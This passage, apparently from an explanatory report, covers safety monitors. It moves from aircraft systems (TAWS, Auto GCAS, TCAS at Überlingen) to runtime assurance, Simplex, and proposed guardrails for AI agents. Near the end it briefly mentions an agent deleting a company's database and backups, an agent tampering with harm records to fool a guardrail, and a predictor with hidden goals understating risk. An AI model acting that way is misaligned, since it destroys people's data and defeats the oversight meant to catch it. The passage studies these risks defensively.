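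Meikle suspects that some pilots think they have more time than they do, and that others do not believe the warnings. Many pilots also know how the TAWS connects to the rest of the aircraft but have never learned what makes it sound. Simulator practice could correct a pilot's sense of time, but pilots who do not believe the warnings need fewer nuisance alerts at places such as Henderson Executive Airport near Las Vegas, where pilots have reported alerts on a long visual approach.

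The association has also written new simulator scenarios. In one, the crew receive a wrong altimeter setting, so their instruments show them on the correct path when the aircraft is too low. Meikle says pilots find it "eye-opening". They learn from it that a warning can be right even when every other instrument appears to contradict it, a possibility the captain at Mount Salak dismissed.

In its May/June 2026 magazine, the NBAA was still inviting pilots to take the survey, and it planned to use the answers to make recommendations to manufacturers. Pilots can report that they distrusted an alert or thought they had time, but the survey will probably undercount inattentional deafness because pilots can't report alerts they never noticed.

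## What changes when the monitor can take control?

The captain at Mount Salak switched off a correct warning, and the Airblue first officer believed one but did not take the controls. A monitor that could fly the aircraft would not have needed either of them to act. But a false alert from such a monitor makes the aircraft perform an unnecessary manoeuvre, so unwanted alerts matter even more than they do for a TAWS.

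The best-documented example is the US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which pulls a fighter away from the ground if the pilot has not. Between 1992 and 2004, the Air Force had 34 CFIT accidents with F-16 fighters that killed 24 people, according to DefenceTalk's *Partnership refines, integrates life-saving auto collision avoidance technology* (2012). A Defense Department study in 2005–06 found that the CFIT rate had not changed despite numerous ground warning systems, as Niedober, Ho and colleagues (2014) report in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*.

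Airlines had much better results with warnings, probably in large part because airliners fly so differently. A fighter pilot dives at the ground on purpose, so a warning early enough to be useful will often sound during a normal attack. *Application of Ground Collision Avoidance System Nuisance Criteria* (Huffman, Skoog and colleagues, 1998) notes that pilots quickly learned to tune out such warnings or turned the systems off. Fighter pilots can also pass out in hard turns, when blood drains from the brain, and then they can't respond to any warning.

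Engineers began work on Auto GCAS in 1984, but the system took three decades to reach ordinary squadrons. Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* describes how Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, reviewed the programme in 2003 and found that an earlier accident study had not accounted for flying hours. After adding them, he found that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft happened because pilots reacted too late or were incapacitated, rather than because of combat or mechanical failure.

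### Predicting the recovery

A TAWS projects the aircraft's present path, whereas Auto GCAS projects the path the aircraft would follow if it began an automatic recovery now. Auto GCAS therefore allows a steep dive as long as the predicted recovery clears the ground.

Skoog (2009) describes the calculation in *Flight Testing ACAT/FRRP*. The computer starts from the aircraft's position and motion and models the recovery in three phases. First, the aircraft continues its current motion for a short delay. It then rolls until its wings are level and pulls up at 5 g, five times the normal force of gravity. Finally, it climbs away in a straight line. The model includes the aircraft's mass and available thrust because the same manoeuvre takes more room in a heavily loaded jet.

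The computer scans the stored terrain map ahead of the aircraft. It sorts the elevation points into distance bands and keeps only the highest in each, which produces a side view of the highest terrain the aircraft could meet. It continually compares the predicted recovery path with this profile, adding buffers for errors in the position, the map and the recovery model. When the two touch, the autopilot flies the recovery and returns control to the pilot once the danger has passed.

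The pilot can stop the recovery at any time. A pilot who has lost track of which way is up can also start one. On the head-up display, a glass panel in the pilot's line of sight, two arrowheads move towards each other as a recovery gets closer and meet when it begins.

### The last 1.5 seconds

How late can a recovery start? If the aircraft's wings are already level and its speed stays constant, the height it loses while pulling out of a dive is

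height lost = (speed² / g) × ln[(n − cos γ) / (n − 1)]

γ is the dive angle and n is the strength of the pull in multiples of g. An F-16 diving at 30 degrees and 450 knots descends 380 feet every second. In a 5 g pull-up it loses about 590 feet before it levels off. At 2 g it would lose about 2,250 feet, so it would have to start pulling up more than four seconds earlier.

| Point in the dive | Height above the ground | Time left to start a 5 g recovery |
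|---|---|---|
| Last moment for a 2 g recovery | 2,250 ft | 4.4 s |
| Warning that gives the pilot two seconds to react | 1,350 ft | 2 s |
| Earliest automatic recovery that pilots accept | 1,160 ft | 1.5 s |
| Last moment for a 5 g recovery | 590 ft | 0 s |

To pilots, a recovery felt like interference if it began more than about 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. This figure comes from flight tests that began in 1997, when Sweden joined the programme. Pilots flew towards terrain in various conditions and pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort. They then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they intended. The engineers had previously defined a nuisance by height above the ground, but they found that time worked better because one limit could cover shallow and steep dives at any speed.

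Niedober and colleagues conclude that a warning system cannot avoid nuisance alerts. Even an alert pilot needs at least two seconds to begin a proper recovery reliably, so a useful warning has to come at least half a second before pilots will accept it. A system could act late enough for pilots to accept only if it didn't have to wait for them to react. The argument depends on test pilots who knew exactly where the ground was and had nothing else to attend to. In a study for the FAA, *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System*, LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024) judge that taking over from a disoriented civilian pilot 4 to 10 seconds before the last moment would be acceptable.

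A monitor that waits longer before taking control interrupts fewer normal dives, because pilots who mean to pull up have more time to do so. Suppose, with invented figures, that pilots on normal attacks pull up an average of 4 seconds before the last moment when recovery is possible, with a standard deviation of 1 second. A monitor that takes over with 3 seconds left would interrupt 16% of these dives, compared with 2.3% at 2 seconds and 0.6% at 1.5 seconds. An unconscious pilot doesn't pull up at all, so the monitor catches that dive at any of these settings. Lowering a TAWS's sensitivity usually reduces its recall, but waiting longer makes this monitor more precise without reducing recall, provided that the late recovery works.

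This leaves a thin margin for error. In the example, 1.5 seconds corresponds to 570 feet, and every buffer has to fit within that. Niedober and colleagues describe the 1.5 seconds as an error budget. *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, by Koltai, Ho and colleagues, gives it as the moment when the recovery starts. The two descriptions agree if the buffers use up the whole budget. If the map is wrong by more than the buffers allow, or the aircraft pulls up more weakly than the model predicts, there is no time for a second attempt or for the pilot to step in.

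### Why preventing collisions comes third

The Air Force required Auto GCAS, in order of priority, to do no harm, to avoid impeding the pilot, and to prevent collisions. Doing no harm means that the system must not make the aircraft lose control, exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot, or put them in danger. To avoid impeding the pilot, it must still let them fly low, attack ground targets and keep close formation.

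This order determines what the system does when its data are doubtful. According to Skoog, the system should manoeuvre only if it is reasonably certain not to make the situation worse. It therefore checks its own inputs and does not act if the position looks unreliable, even though the aircraft may be about to crash. The designers accepted some misses in exchange for fewer harmful interventions. A sudden 5 g pull, for example, can be deadly if another jet is flying just above.

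Ranking the pilot's freedom above collision avoidance can save more lives, because pilots can switch Auto GCAS off if it annoys them. A version that could prevent 98% of crashes would prevent only 49% if half the pilots switched it off, so a version that could prevent only 80% but stayed on in every aircraft would do much better.

### Tests and confirmed saves

The final round of flight tests began in 2009. The crews simulated every run before flying it. They started with at least four seconds of reaction time, then reduced it to three, two and finally 1.5 seconds, stopping earlier if they became uncomfortable. The planned runs included vertical dives, inverted flight and speeds from 200 knots to the aircraft's maximum. According to Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFRL concludes automatic ground collision avoidance flight testing*, an engineer on board the last flight saw dirt rising from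 the desert floor as the jet flew low with no nuisance activations.

Shapiro reports a total of 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 flights, with no failures. By the rule of three, this supports an upper limit on the failure rate of about one in 560 recoveries. That limit applies only to conditions like those in the tests, where the crew had planned each dive and chosen the terrain.

The Air Force began fitting Auto GCAS to its F-16s in 2014. In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn of more than 8 g, and the jet fell from an altitude of over three miles to below 4,400 feet. The instructor, in another aircraft, repeatedly radioed "Two recover". These calls were in effect warnings, but the student could not hear them. With less than four seconds left before impact, Auto GCAS rolled the aircraft upright and pulled up. The student regained consciousness during the recovery and helped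 to complete it.

The instructor learned only from the head-up display recording whether the student or the computer had flown the recovery. Such recordings make a confirmed save much stronger evidence than a pilot's report that a TAWS alert probably prevented a crash. The system acts so late that the aircraft would hit the ground if neither the system nor the pilot acted within another second or two.

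Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* lists 12 such saves, involving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* also lists 12 F-16s and adds three F-22s, including one whose pilot became disoriented over Alaska in June 2020. Before the system entered service, the Air Force predicted that it would save 14 F-16s and 10 lives over the rest of the fleet's life. By these counts, it has already saved nearly as many F-16s as predicted and more pilots.

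The figure of 13 pilots assumes that everyone on board would have died. The 34 crashes from 1992 to 2004 killed 24 people, and some pilots survived, presumably by ejecting. At that rate, 12 crashes would have killed eight or nine people. The true number is probably between nine and 13, since an unconscious pilot cannot eject.

The often-repeated figure of 98%, by contrast, is a judgement about past crashes, like the Volpe Center's figure for EGPWS. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives it as the share of F-16 CFIT deaths that the system can prevent. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, explain that the designers aimed for a system that would have prevented up to 98% of past accidents.

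The saves cannot confirm it, because Lockheed Martin and the laboratory do not report how many equipped aircraft hit the ground anyway. Koltai and colleagues heard a rumour of one such failure, but the aircraft that crashed did not have Auto GCAS. Even if the system had faced 12 dives and stopped all of them, its true success rate could plausibly be as low as 78%. Comparing CFIT accidents per flying hour before and after 2014 would be more informative, and would also include accidents in which pilots had switched the system off.

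### Do pilots trust it?

Koltai and colleagues surveyed and interviewed 15 experimental test pilots who had flown with Auto GCAS, which can take the controls of a fighter jet. On a scale of automation from 1 to 10, most were comfortable with level 7, at which the computer does the whole job and then tells the human. The pilots said that the system never activated before they would have pulled up themselves. Lyons and colleagues, who analysed the same case, identify this lack of false alarms as the main reason the pilots trusted it. It also helped that the system flew the recovery that pilots learn in training.

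These pilots had helped to develop the system, which probably made them more favourable to it, as Koltai and colleagues acknowledge. Ho, Sadler and colleagues therefore interviewed operational F-16 pilots during the system's early years in service (*A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, 2017). These pilots also generally received it well. They trusted the system more after hearing that it had saved lives, and when something went wrong, they tended to blame the hardware. An activation did not damage a pilot's reputation, which matters because a pilot who feared embarrassment would have a reason to switch the system off.

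In a separate online survey, 142 operational Air Force fighter pilots described their attitudes to the system. Only 17 of them (about 12%) had ever experienced an activation, so most of the answers reflect training, stories and general attitudes to technology. At least some of those activations were not confirmed saves, because the whole fleet had only 12 confirmed F-16 saves. They may have been nuisance activations, demonstrations, or recoveries that the pilot was about to make anyway.

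None of the three studies measured how pilots fly with the system, but three of the 15 test pilots said that having Auto GCAS would change the way they flew, and one already flew lower with more comfort. The arrowheads on the display could encourage lower flying, because a pilot can use them to judge how much lower the aircraft can go. Test pilots disagreed about whether the arrowheads should be on by default. Koltai and colleagues suggest a simulator experiment comparing the altitudes of pilots with and without the arrowheads. If pilots rely on the system to fly closer to the ground, they spend more time depending on a margin of 1.5 seconds.

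### Opposite orders over Überlingen

Auto GCAS has a clear rule that the computer may take control and the pilot may take it back. A 2002 collision over southern Germany shows what can happen without a clear rule about who has authority.

On the night of July 1, a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev Tu-154 passenger jet and a DHL Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were converging at 36,000 feet near the town of Überlingen. Both had TCAS, a look-ahead monitor for collisions between aircraft. TCAS units communicate with each other so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend. But TCAS only advises the pilots, who still fly the aircraft.

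The air traffic controller in Zurich, who was covering two workstations alone, noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, the Tupolev's TCAS ordered a climb and the 757's TCAS ordered a descent. The 757's crew obeyed. One of the Tupolev's pilots pointed out the order to climb, but the controller repeated the instruction to descend, and the crew followed the controller. Both aircraft descended and collided about 36 seconds after the TCAS orders, killing all 71 people on board.

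Either TCAS or the controller could have prevented the collision if both crews had treated that source's orders as final. If both crews had followed TCAS, the aircraft would have moved apart. If neither aircraft had carried TCAS, the 757 would have stayed level while the Tupolev descended on the controller's instruction, and they would probably have missed each other. Neither the controller nor TCAS had access to the other's orders, so neither could adjust to them.

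The German investigators found the rules on TCAS incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's operating manual treated the controller's instructions as the most important protection against collisions and TCAS as an additional aid. In 2003 ICAO made it explicit that pilots must follow a TCAS order even if a controller says the opposite. The rule has to exist before the emergency because pilots have little time to respond. According to LeClair and colleagues, TCAS gives its orders 15 to 35 seconds before the aircraft are closest, and the certification standard assumes that a pilot takes five of those seconds to respond.

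Connecting the monitor to the autopilot removes the delay but leaves open whether the pilot or the monitor has priority. A disoriented pilot may feel that a correct recovery is wrong and cancel it. LeClair and colleagues recommend keeping the warning on after the pilot disconnects the system, for as long as the terrain is a threat.

### What a takeover requires

A monitor can take control safely only if it has a fallback action that works from the aircraft's present position and rarely uses it when nothing is wrong. An F-16 has an excellent fallback because it can pull up hard and has the power to keep climbing. Engineers can state formally when such an action exists and, for some systems, prove that it will work.

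A light aircraft has fewer options. If it climbs at 700 feet per minute and 75 knots, it gains about 560 feet per nautical mile. Many mountain valleys rise faster than that, so a straight climb would hit the hillside and the only way out may be a turn. Autopilots on civilian aircraft generally pull less than 2 g. LeClair and colleagues report that this may be enough to avoid the terrain if the system can choose among several escape paths. It can then wait to act until only one path still works.

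Keeping false interventions rare may be harder than preventing crashes. Hook, Urban and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System*, tested a NASA system adapted for light aircraft. In more than 60,000 simulated emergencies, it prevented 98.5% of the crashes. They then ran it on recordings of more than 8,000 real flights, and it would have taken control unnecessarily on over 30% of them, mostly near airports. On some of these flights, the pilots were practising emergency landings or touching down and taking off again.

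The recordings cover just over 3,000 flying hours. General aviation in the United States has about one fatal accident of any kind per 100,000 hours, so the expected number in the sample is only 0.03, and practically every takeover would have been unnecessary. LeClair and colleagues had found few nuisance activations when they flew a related version of the software, but they made only 53 flights. At a rate of 30%, about 16 of those flights should still have had one, so the software's settings or the definitions of a nuisance probably differed. The recordings also contained altitude errors, which caused some of the false activations.

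Even a system that rarely intervenes may do harm when it does. To weigh this against its benefits, LeClair and colleagues borrow a measure from TCAS:

risk ratio = (crashes it cannot prevent + crashes it fails to prevent + crashes it causes) / crashes without the system

Suppose there would be 100 crashes without the system. With it, 10 still happen because they are of a kind it cannot prevent, 3 happen because it fails, and it causes 2 new ones. The ratio of crashes with the system to crashes without it is then 0.15. The ratio would be the same if the system never failed but caused 5 crashes. LeClair and colleagues argue that regulators should set a stricter limit on the crashes a system causes, and they point to the Boeing 737 MAX. In 2018 and 2019, automatic software on two of these airliners repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor reading, and 346 people died.

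One proposal would limit faulty activations that create a risk of collision to one per 100,000 flying hours en route and one per 10,000 near airports. The en-route limit alone is about as high as the present rate of fatal accidents from all causes, so the proposal is tolerable only if pilots disconnect the system in nearly every case. Pilots can see in clear daylight that the ground is not close, but in cloud they have to check their other instruments before disconnecting the system, while the autopilot is already flying the wrong manoeuvre.

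## When can a monitor guarantee safety?

Tests can show that a system such as Auto GCAS works in the dives that pilots have flown, but not that it will work in every other dive. For some systems, engineers can prove that a monitor will prevent harm whatever the main controller does. They call this approach runtime assurance. It pairs a complex, unverified controller with a simple monitor and a trusted fallback. The monitor switches to the fallback while the fallback can still prevent harm. The proof depends on assumptions that are reasonable for a car approaching a wall, but much harder to satisfy for an AI agent working on a company's computers.

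The best-known version is the Simplex architecture of Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), it was originally meant to let engineers test new controllers on safety-critical systems and update the software while the systems were running.

Sha illustrates the idea in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* with a program that sorts a list. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow sorting program is correct but cannot do the same for a faster, more complicated one. They can still use the fast program if it can only rearrange the items, not change or delete them, and a simple check confirms that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the final list is always correct even if the fast program is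 full of errors.

A steering command is harder to check, because there may be no way to tell whether it is the right one. But the monitor only has to check whether the fallback could still recover after the command is carried out. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has sophisticated normal flight control software and secondary software that uses control laws from the older 747, which had been in use for over 25 years. The normal software should keep the aircraft within conditions the secondary software can handle.

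### The rule and its proof

A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything yet, but no driver could stop it in time. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, use this example to show why a monitor cannot simply check whether anything is wrong at the moment. The rule needs three definitions:

- An allowed state is one in which no harm has occurred.
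- A resting state is an allowed state in which the fallback can hold the system indefinitely, such as a car standing still.
- A recoverable state is an allowed state from which the fallback will bring the system to a resting state within a fixed number of steps, passing only through allowed states.

Let F(x, a) be the state that follows if the system is in state x and takes action a. Let b(x) be the fallback's action in state x, and R the set of recoverable states. The monitor's rule is then

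take action a if F(x, a) is in R; otherwise take b(x)

The proof is by induction. Suppose the system is in a recoverable state. If the monitor allows the proposed action, the next state is recoverable, because the monitor has checked that it is. If the monitor refuses, the fallback takes the first step of a route that leads to a resting state through allowed states. The rest of the route leads there too, so the next state is also recoverable. If the system is already in a resting state, the fallback keeps it in one. A recoverable state is therefore always followed by another, and a system that starts in one never leaves the allowed states.

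The proof holds for any main controller, including a neural network, a tired pilot or a program written to cause a crash. The monitor looks one action ahead and then predicts only the fallback, which is much simpler than predicting what the controller will do later. Auto GCAS likewise predicts only its own recovery.

The assumptions are more demanding, and aviation has examples of how each can fail:

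| Assumption | How it can fail in an aircraft |
|---|---|
| The monitor has the correct state | A wrongly set altimeter makes the aircraft appear higher than it is |
| Errors in the model stay within known limits | A mountain is 1,000 feet higher than the database lists |
| The definition of danger is complete | A pull-up avoids the ground but hits another jet above |
| The fallback works | The valley rises faster than a light aircraft can climb |
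| The monitor runs at every step | The pilot has switched it off |

Software faults alone can break the last assumption. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. If a fault in the operating system crashes the monitor or the fallback, the guarantee no longer holds. Sha therefore requires engineers to verify that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple components, and that those components always run on time.

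### How much room does a car need?

Suppose a car is travelling towards an obstacle at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). It can brake at 5 m/s², and the monitor checks it every half second. If the monitor lets the car continue at its present speed, it will cover another 10 metres before the next check, and must still be able to stop after that:

distance needed = speed × time between checks + speed² / (2 × deceleration)

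= 20 × 0.5 + 20² / (2 × 5) = 10 + 40 = 50 metres

The monitor therefore lets the car continue if the obstacle is at least 50 metres away, and otherwise brakes fully. Full braking is the fallback, and a stationary car is the resting state.

Now suppose the road is wet and the car can brake at only 4 m/s². It needs 60 metres to stop, but the monitor still lets it continue when it is 50 metres from the obstacle. When the monitor brakes half a second later, the car has 40 metres left and hits the obstacle at 8.9 m/s (32 km/h). The logic of the proof is still valid, but its assumption about how hard the car can brake is false.

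| Actual deceleration | Distance needed | Impact speed if the monitor assumes 5 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s² | 50 m | No impact |
| 4 m/s² | 60 m | 8.9 m/s |
| 3 m/s² | 77 m | 12.6 m/s |
| 2 m/s² | 110 m | 15.5 m/s |

Engineers can restore the guarantee by assuming the weakest braking they consider possible. But a monitor that assumes 2 m/s² will require 110 metres even on a dry road, where 50 would be enough, and in traffic it would brake constantly. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (2026) describes a similar problem with switching rules that engineers calculate in advance. Such rules need little computing power, but they can be so conservative that they rule out many states from which the system could recover. A monitor that measured the road's grip could adjust the distance, but the guarantee would then depend on the measurement being accurate.

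### Shields and filters for learned controllers

Engineers often train controllers by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from the rewards. A program learning to drive by this method will try some dangerous actions first. A shield is a runtime assurance monitor that blocks unsafe actions during learning, so the program can experiment without crashing. The shield can stay in place after training, since nobody can check what a large neural network will do in every situation.

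A basic Simplex monitor can only pass on the controller's command or switch to the fallback. Near the boundary it may switch rapidly between them, which wears out machinery and is unpleasant for passengers. One remedy is to keep the fallback in control until the danger has clearly passed, as Auto GCAS does. Another is a safety filter, which finds the safe command closest to the controller's. A predictive safety filter does this by simulating a command followed by the fallback.

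Suppose the car is 52 metres from the obstacle and its controller commands an acceleration of 2 m/s². After half a second at that rate, the car would be going too fast to stop in time. A Simplex monitor would brake at 5 m/s², while a filter would reduce the acceleration to 0.9 m/s², about the most that still leaves room to stop.

The fallback can be a neural network too. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, show that checks during operation can replace a proof that the fallback is always safe. In such designs, the fallback repeatedly generates escape plans, and the monitor accepts only those that pass its check. If a new plan fails, the system can follow the last one that passed. In one case study, neural networks kept groups of F-16s from colliding even though the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands.

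A neural network is harder to avoid in the monitor's own perception. A monitor on a self-driving car has to detect other vehicles, which usually requires machine learning, as Bloomfield and Rushby note in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024). If its camera software misses a pedestrian, the monitor's safety proof will be valid only for a road without that pedestrian. A second copy of the software may miss the same pedestrian. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) warns that duplicating learned components leaves such shared faults in place, and favours combining different algorithms or kinds of sensor.

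### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) want guarantees of this kind for AI systems in general. Their proposal combines a world model, a safety specification that defines the acceptable effects, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification according to the world model. If a full proof is impossible, the verifier may instead give an upper limit on the probability of harm.

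The world model has to cover every future effect that matters to the specification. For the agent about to delete a folder to free disk space, this means the files, the programs that read them, when those programs run, and the people who might restore a backup or start another program. The specification has to rule out broken invoices without ruling out every deletion.

The paper grades world models from level 0 to level 5 and specifications from level 0 to level 7, by how much safety each would provide if it worked. An opaque trained simulator is a level 1 world model, and written rules interpreted by an opaque AI are a level 2 specification. The guardrail of Chen and colleagues, which relies on a language model and written policies, would therefore be near the bottom of both scales. Causal models that experts have fully audited and specifications in formal logic rank higher.

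People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest describing a set of things a person might do, without assigning probabilities, and requiring the system to be safe for all of them. This avoids having to predict anyone's behaviour. But if the set includes a colleague running any program at any time, the verifier will approve very little.

One objection is that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply, first, that the model can include its own uncertainty. If the chance that it is wrong is at most ε at each step, a plan of n steps that the verifier has proved safe will be safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This guarantee is open about its uncertainty, but it can be very weak. If the chance of error is at most 0.1% per step, a plan of 1,000 steps is guaranteed only a 37% chance of being safe.

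They also argue that an AI system could carry out a complicated plan to harm humanity only if the world were predictable enough to plan in, in which case sufficiently accurate models must be possible. But such a model might exist only inside the dangerous system, in a form that nobody can audit. The argument also does not cover accidents. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database did not need an accurate model of the world to do so.

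Finally, they reply that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit. This is an advantage because other people can then look for mistakes, but the assumptions may still be false.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, object that guaranteed safe AI leaves out the hardest work. They divide the engineering of a critical system into eight steps and find that the proposal includes only three: describing the environment, writing safety requirements and verifying that the system meets them. The missing steps include hazard analysis, which looks for ways the system could cause harm, and validation, which checks that the requirements cover all those hazards. They say that no accident involving a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure of verification. The failures have been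 in the requirements, as with the Boeing 737 MAX, whose designers did not deal with the hazard of a single faulty sensor.

This is a serious objection, because a proof cannot reveal a hazard that nobody put in the specification. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that the missing steps may be implicit, and nothing in the proposal prevents developers from adding them, but better proof software would not add them automatically. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to surround AI systems with several layers of simpler guards, which still need requirements but not a detailed model of everything the AI might affect.

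### A guardrail that estimates the probability of harm

The correct model of the world may be unknown. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that checks each action against many possible models and blocks it if it would be too dangerous under a plausible one. Developers do not have to write out a safety rule, but they need a source of data about harm.

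Here are some invented figures for the agent that wants to delete the folder:

| Theory | Probability given the evidence | Chance that deletion causes harm |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing uses the folder | 60% | 1% |
| Another service uses it, and there is a backup | 35% | 2% |
| Another service uses it, and there is no backup | 5% | 90% |

The average chance of harm, weighted by the probability of each theory, is 5.8%. A guardrail that used this average and blocked actions above 10% would allow the deletion. The cautious guardrail uses the highest figure from any plausible theory, which is 90%, and blocks it.

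To decide which theories are plausible, the guardrail ranks them from most to least probable. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. With α at 0.04, the guardrail keeps the theory that there is no backup, but with α at 0.1, it drops that theory, estimates the risk at 2%, and allows the deletion.

With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the true chance of harm will never exceed the guardrail's estimate. For this guarantee to hold, α must be smaller than δ times the probability that the guardrail assigned to the true theory before it had any data. Suppose the designers want 99% confidence and the true theory started at one in a million. Then α must be below one in 100 million, so the guardrail must account for extremely unlikely theories, some of which will make almost any action look dangerous. There is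 no guarantee if the true theory was never on the list.

Bengio and colleagues tested several versions of the guardrail in a simple game. In each of 10,000 episodes, an agent chose among 10 actions up to 25 times. It had to learn which actions gave high rewards, but a reward above a certain limit caused an explosion that ended the episode. The guardrail acted as a shield, removing actions it rated too dangerous. When α was close to 0, it rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but little reward. When α was close to 1, it rarely intervened and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it did about as well as the simple average, sometimes with more explosions and sometimes with fewer.

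The game also showed how small risks add up. When the guardrail allowed any action with up to a 10% chance of an explosion, many episodes ended in an explosion, even when it had been given the true theory. If every action carried a 10% risk, the chance of at least one explosion in 25 actions would be 93%. An AI agent may make 1,000 tool calls in a long task, so keeping the total risk below 1% would require a limit of about one in 100,000 for each call.

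Another difficulty is that the guardrail learns from records of harm. The theory that an action causes harm and the theory that it causes recorded harm make the same predictions as long as the records are accurate, so an agent that could alter the records might make a harmful action look safe. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a sufficiently cautious guardrail would keep both theories, and could block the first attempt at tampering if the true theory counts tampering as harm. They leave open how to stop an agent from learning to exploit mistakes in the risk estimates.

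### Could the predictor itself be dangerous?

A guardrail powerful enough to predict the effects of any action might have goals of its own, and understate a risk to achieve them. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers can prevent this through how they train the guardrail. The proposed design, Scientist AI, would learn from text labelled to separate "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that it explains what people say instead of imitating them. Training would reward it only for explaining a fixed set of data, never for what happens after someone uses its predictions.

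They define a dangerous predictor as one that would still cause a serious harm too often when used behind its own guardrail. The main theorem limits the chance that training produces one:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those with a similar training score, before training favours any of them. C is the largest factor by which training could increase that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. These figures are invented, and the paper measures neither quantity for a real system. The paper argues that R is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors, and that C is small because training never rewards the predictor for causing harm.

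The argument covers only hidden goals. It does not address deliberate misuse, the safety of agents built on the predictor, or errors caused by too little data or computing power. Even a predictor with no hidden goals could therefore approve a harmful action.

### What the programmes had produced by late 2026

ARIA, a British government research agency, began its Safeguarded AI programme in 2024 under Dalrymple. The programme aimed to show that AI could work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and to build support for deploying powerful AI only behind a verified "gatekeeper". In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), ARIA announced that it would no longer develop specialised AI systems for this, because general ones were improving so quickly.

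Ammann, who now directs the programme, set out the new plan in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026. It moves £18 million from training AI models to building tools that let AI agents write and check proofs. Ammann considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. The first applications will be in cybersecurity, where there is already some evidence that proofs help. In an earlier US programme, verified software, including the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, one of them a helicopter with people on board. Later applications may combine a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller, as Simplex does.

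Ammann expects that as proofs become easier to produce, people will mainly have to check the specifications and assumptions. This partly answers Bloomfield and Rushby, and the programme is funding tools to help people find hidden assumptions and missing cases. But the plan describes what the tools should do and doesn't show how well they work, and the programme runs until the end of 2027.

LawZero, the Montreal nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, is developing Scientist AI. The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* reports that its immediate goal is a guardrail that companies can attach to existing models. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents the safety argument as a foundation and proposes experiments to test its assumptions. In late November 2026, LawZero's research page featured an overview of the design and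 a study of whether language models can detect changes to their own internal activity, but no test of a guardrail on a working agent. Neither programme appears to have published a monitor with a proven guarantee for a general AI agent.

### When stopping is not safe

A train with a fault can usually stop on the track, while an aeroplane might have to circle at a safe height instead. Software seems more like the train, but an agent may already have made changes that are safe only if it finishes the job.

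Suppose an agent is changing the password of a database that 12 services use. It sets the new password and updates four services, and then the monitor blocks its next action. If the agent stops there, the other eight services can no longer reach the database. A working fallback would restore the old password in the database and the four updated services. This is possible only if someone saved the old password and the fallback has permission to use it.

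The runtime assurance rule would require the monitor to check this before the agent changes the password. The state after the change is recoverable only if the change can be undone or there is a trusted way to finish the job. Developers can make more states recoverable by saving a copy of the system before each risky step, or by grouping changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. The copy has to be out of the agent's reach, unlike the backups at PocketOS.

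A saved copy also becomes less useful with time. An online shop that restores an hour-old copy loses the orders placed since then. Some actions cannot be undone, such as sending an email or publishing a password. The monitor can allow these only if the result is acceptable as it stands. It could hold them for a person to approve, but waiting can also do harm, such as when the agent is trying to block an attack on the company's network.

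The guardrail in the Scientist AI design accounts for this by comparing the risk of an action with the risk of abstaining. It measures the difference in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the chance of harm and the chance of no harm. On this scale, raising the risk from 1% to 2% counts about the same as raising it from 50% to 67%, since both roughly double the odds. A threshold that sensibly allows the first increase would therefore also allow the second. Once abstaining carries a 50% risk, no threshold can make the situation safe, and the monitor would have had to step in several actions earlier.

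## How well do checks before each action work in today's AI agents?

Today's coding agents rely on checks that nobody has proved correct. Before an action runs, a second language model judges whether it is dangerous and can block it. In the developers' own tests, these checks stopped most dangerous actions and rarely blocked harmless ones. They do much worse when it is unclear what the user has authorised.

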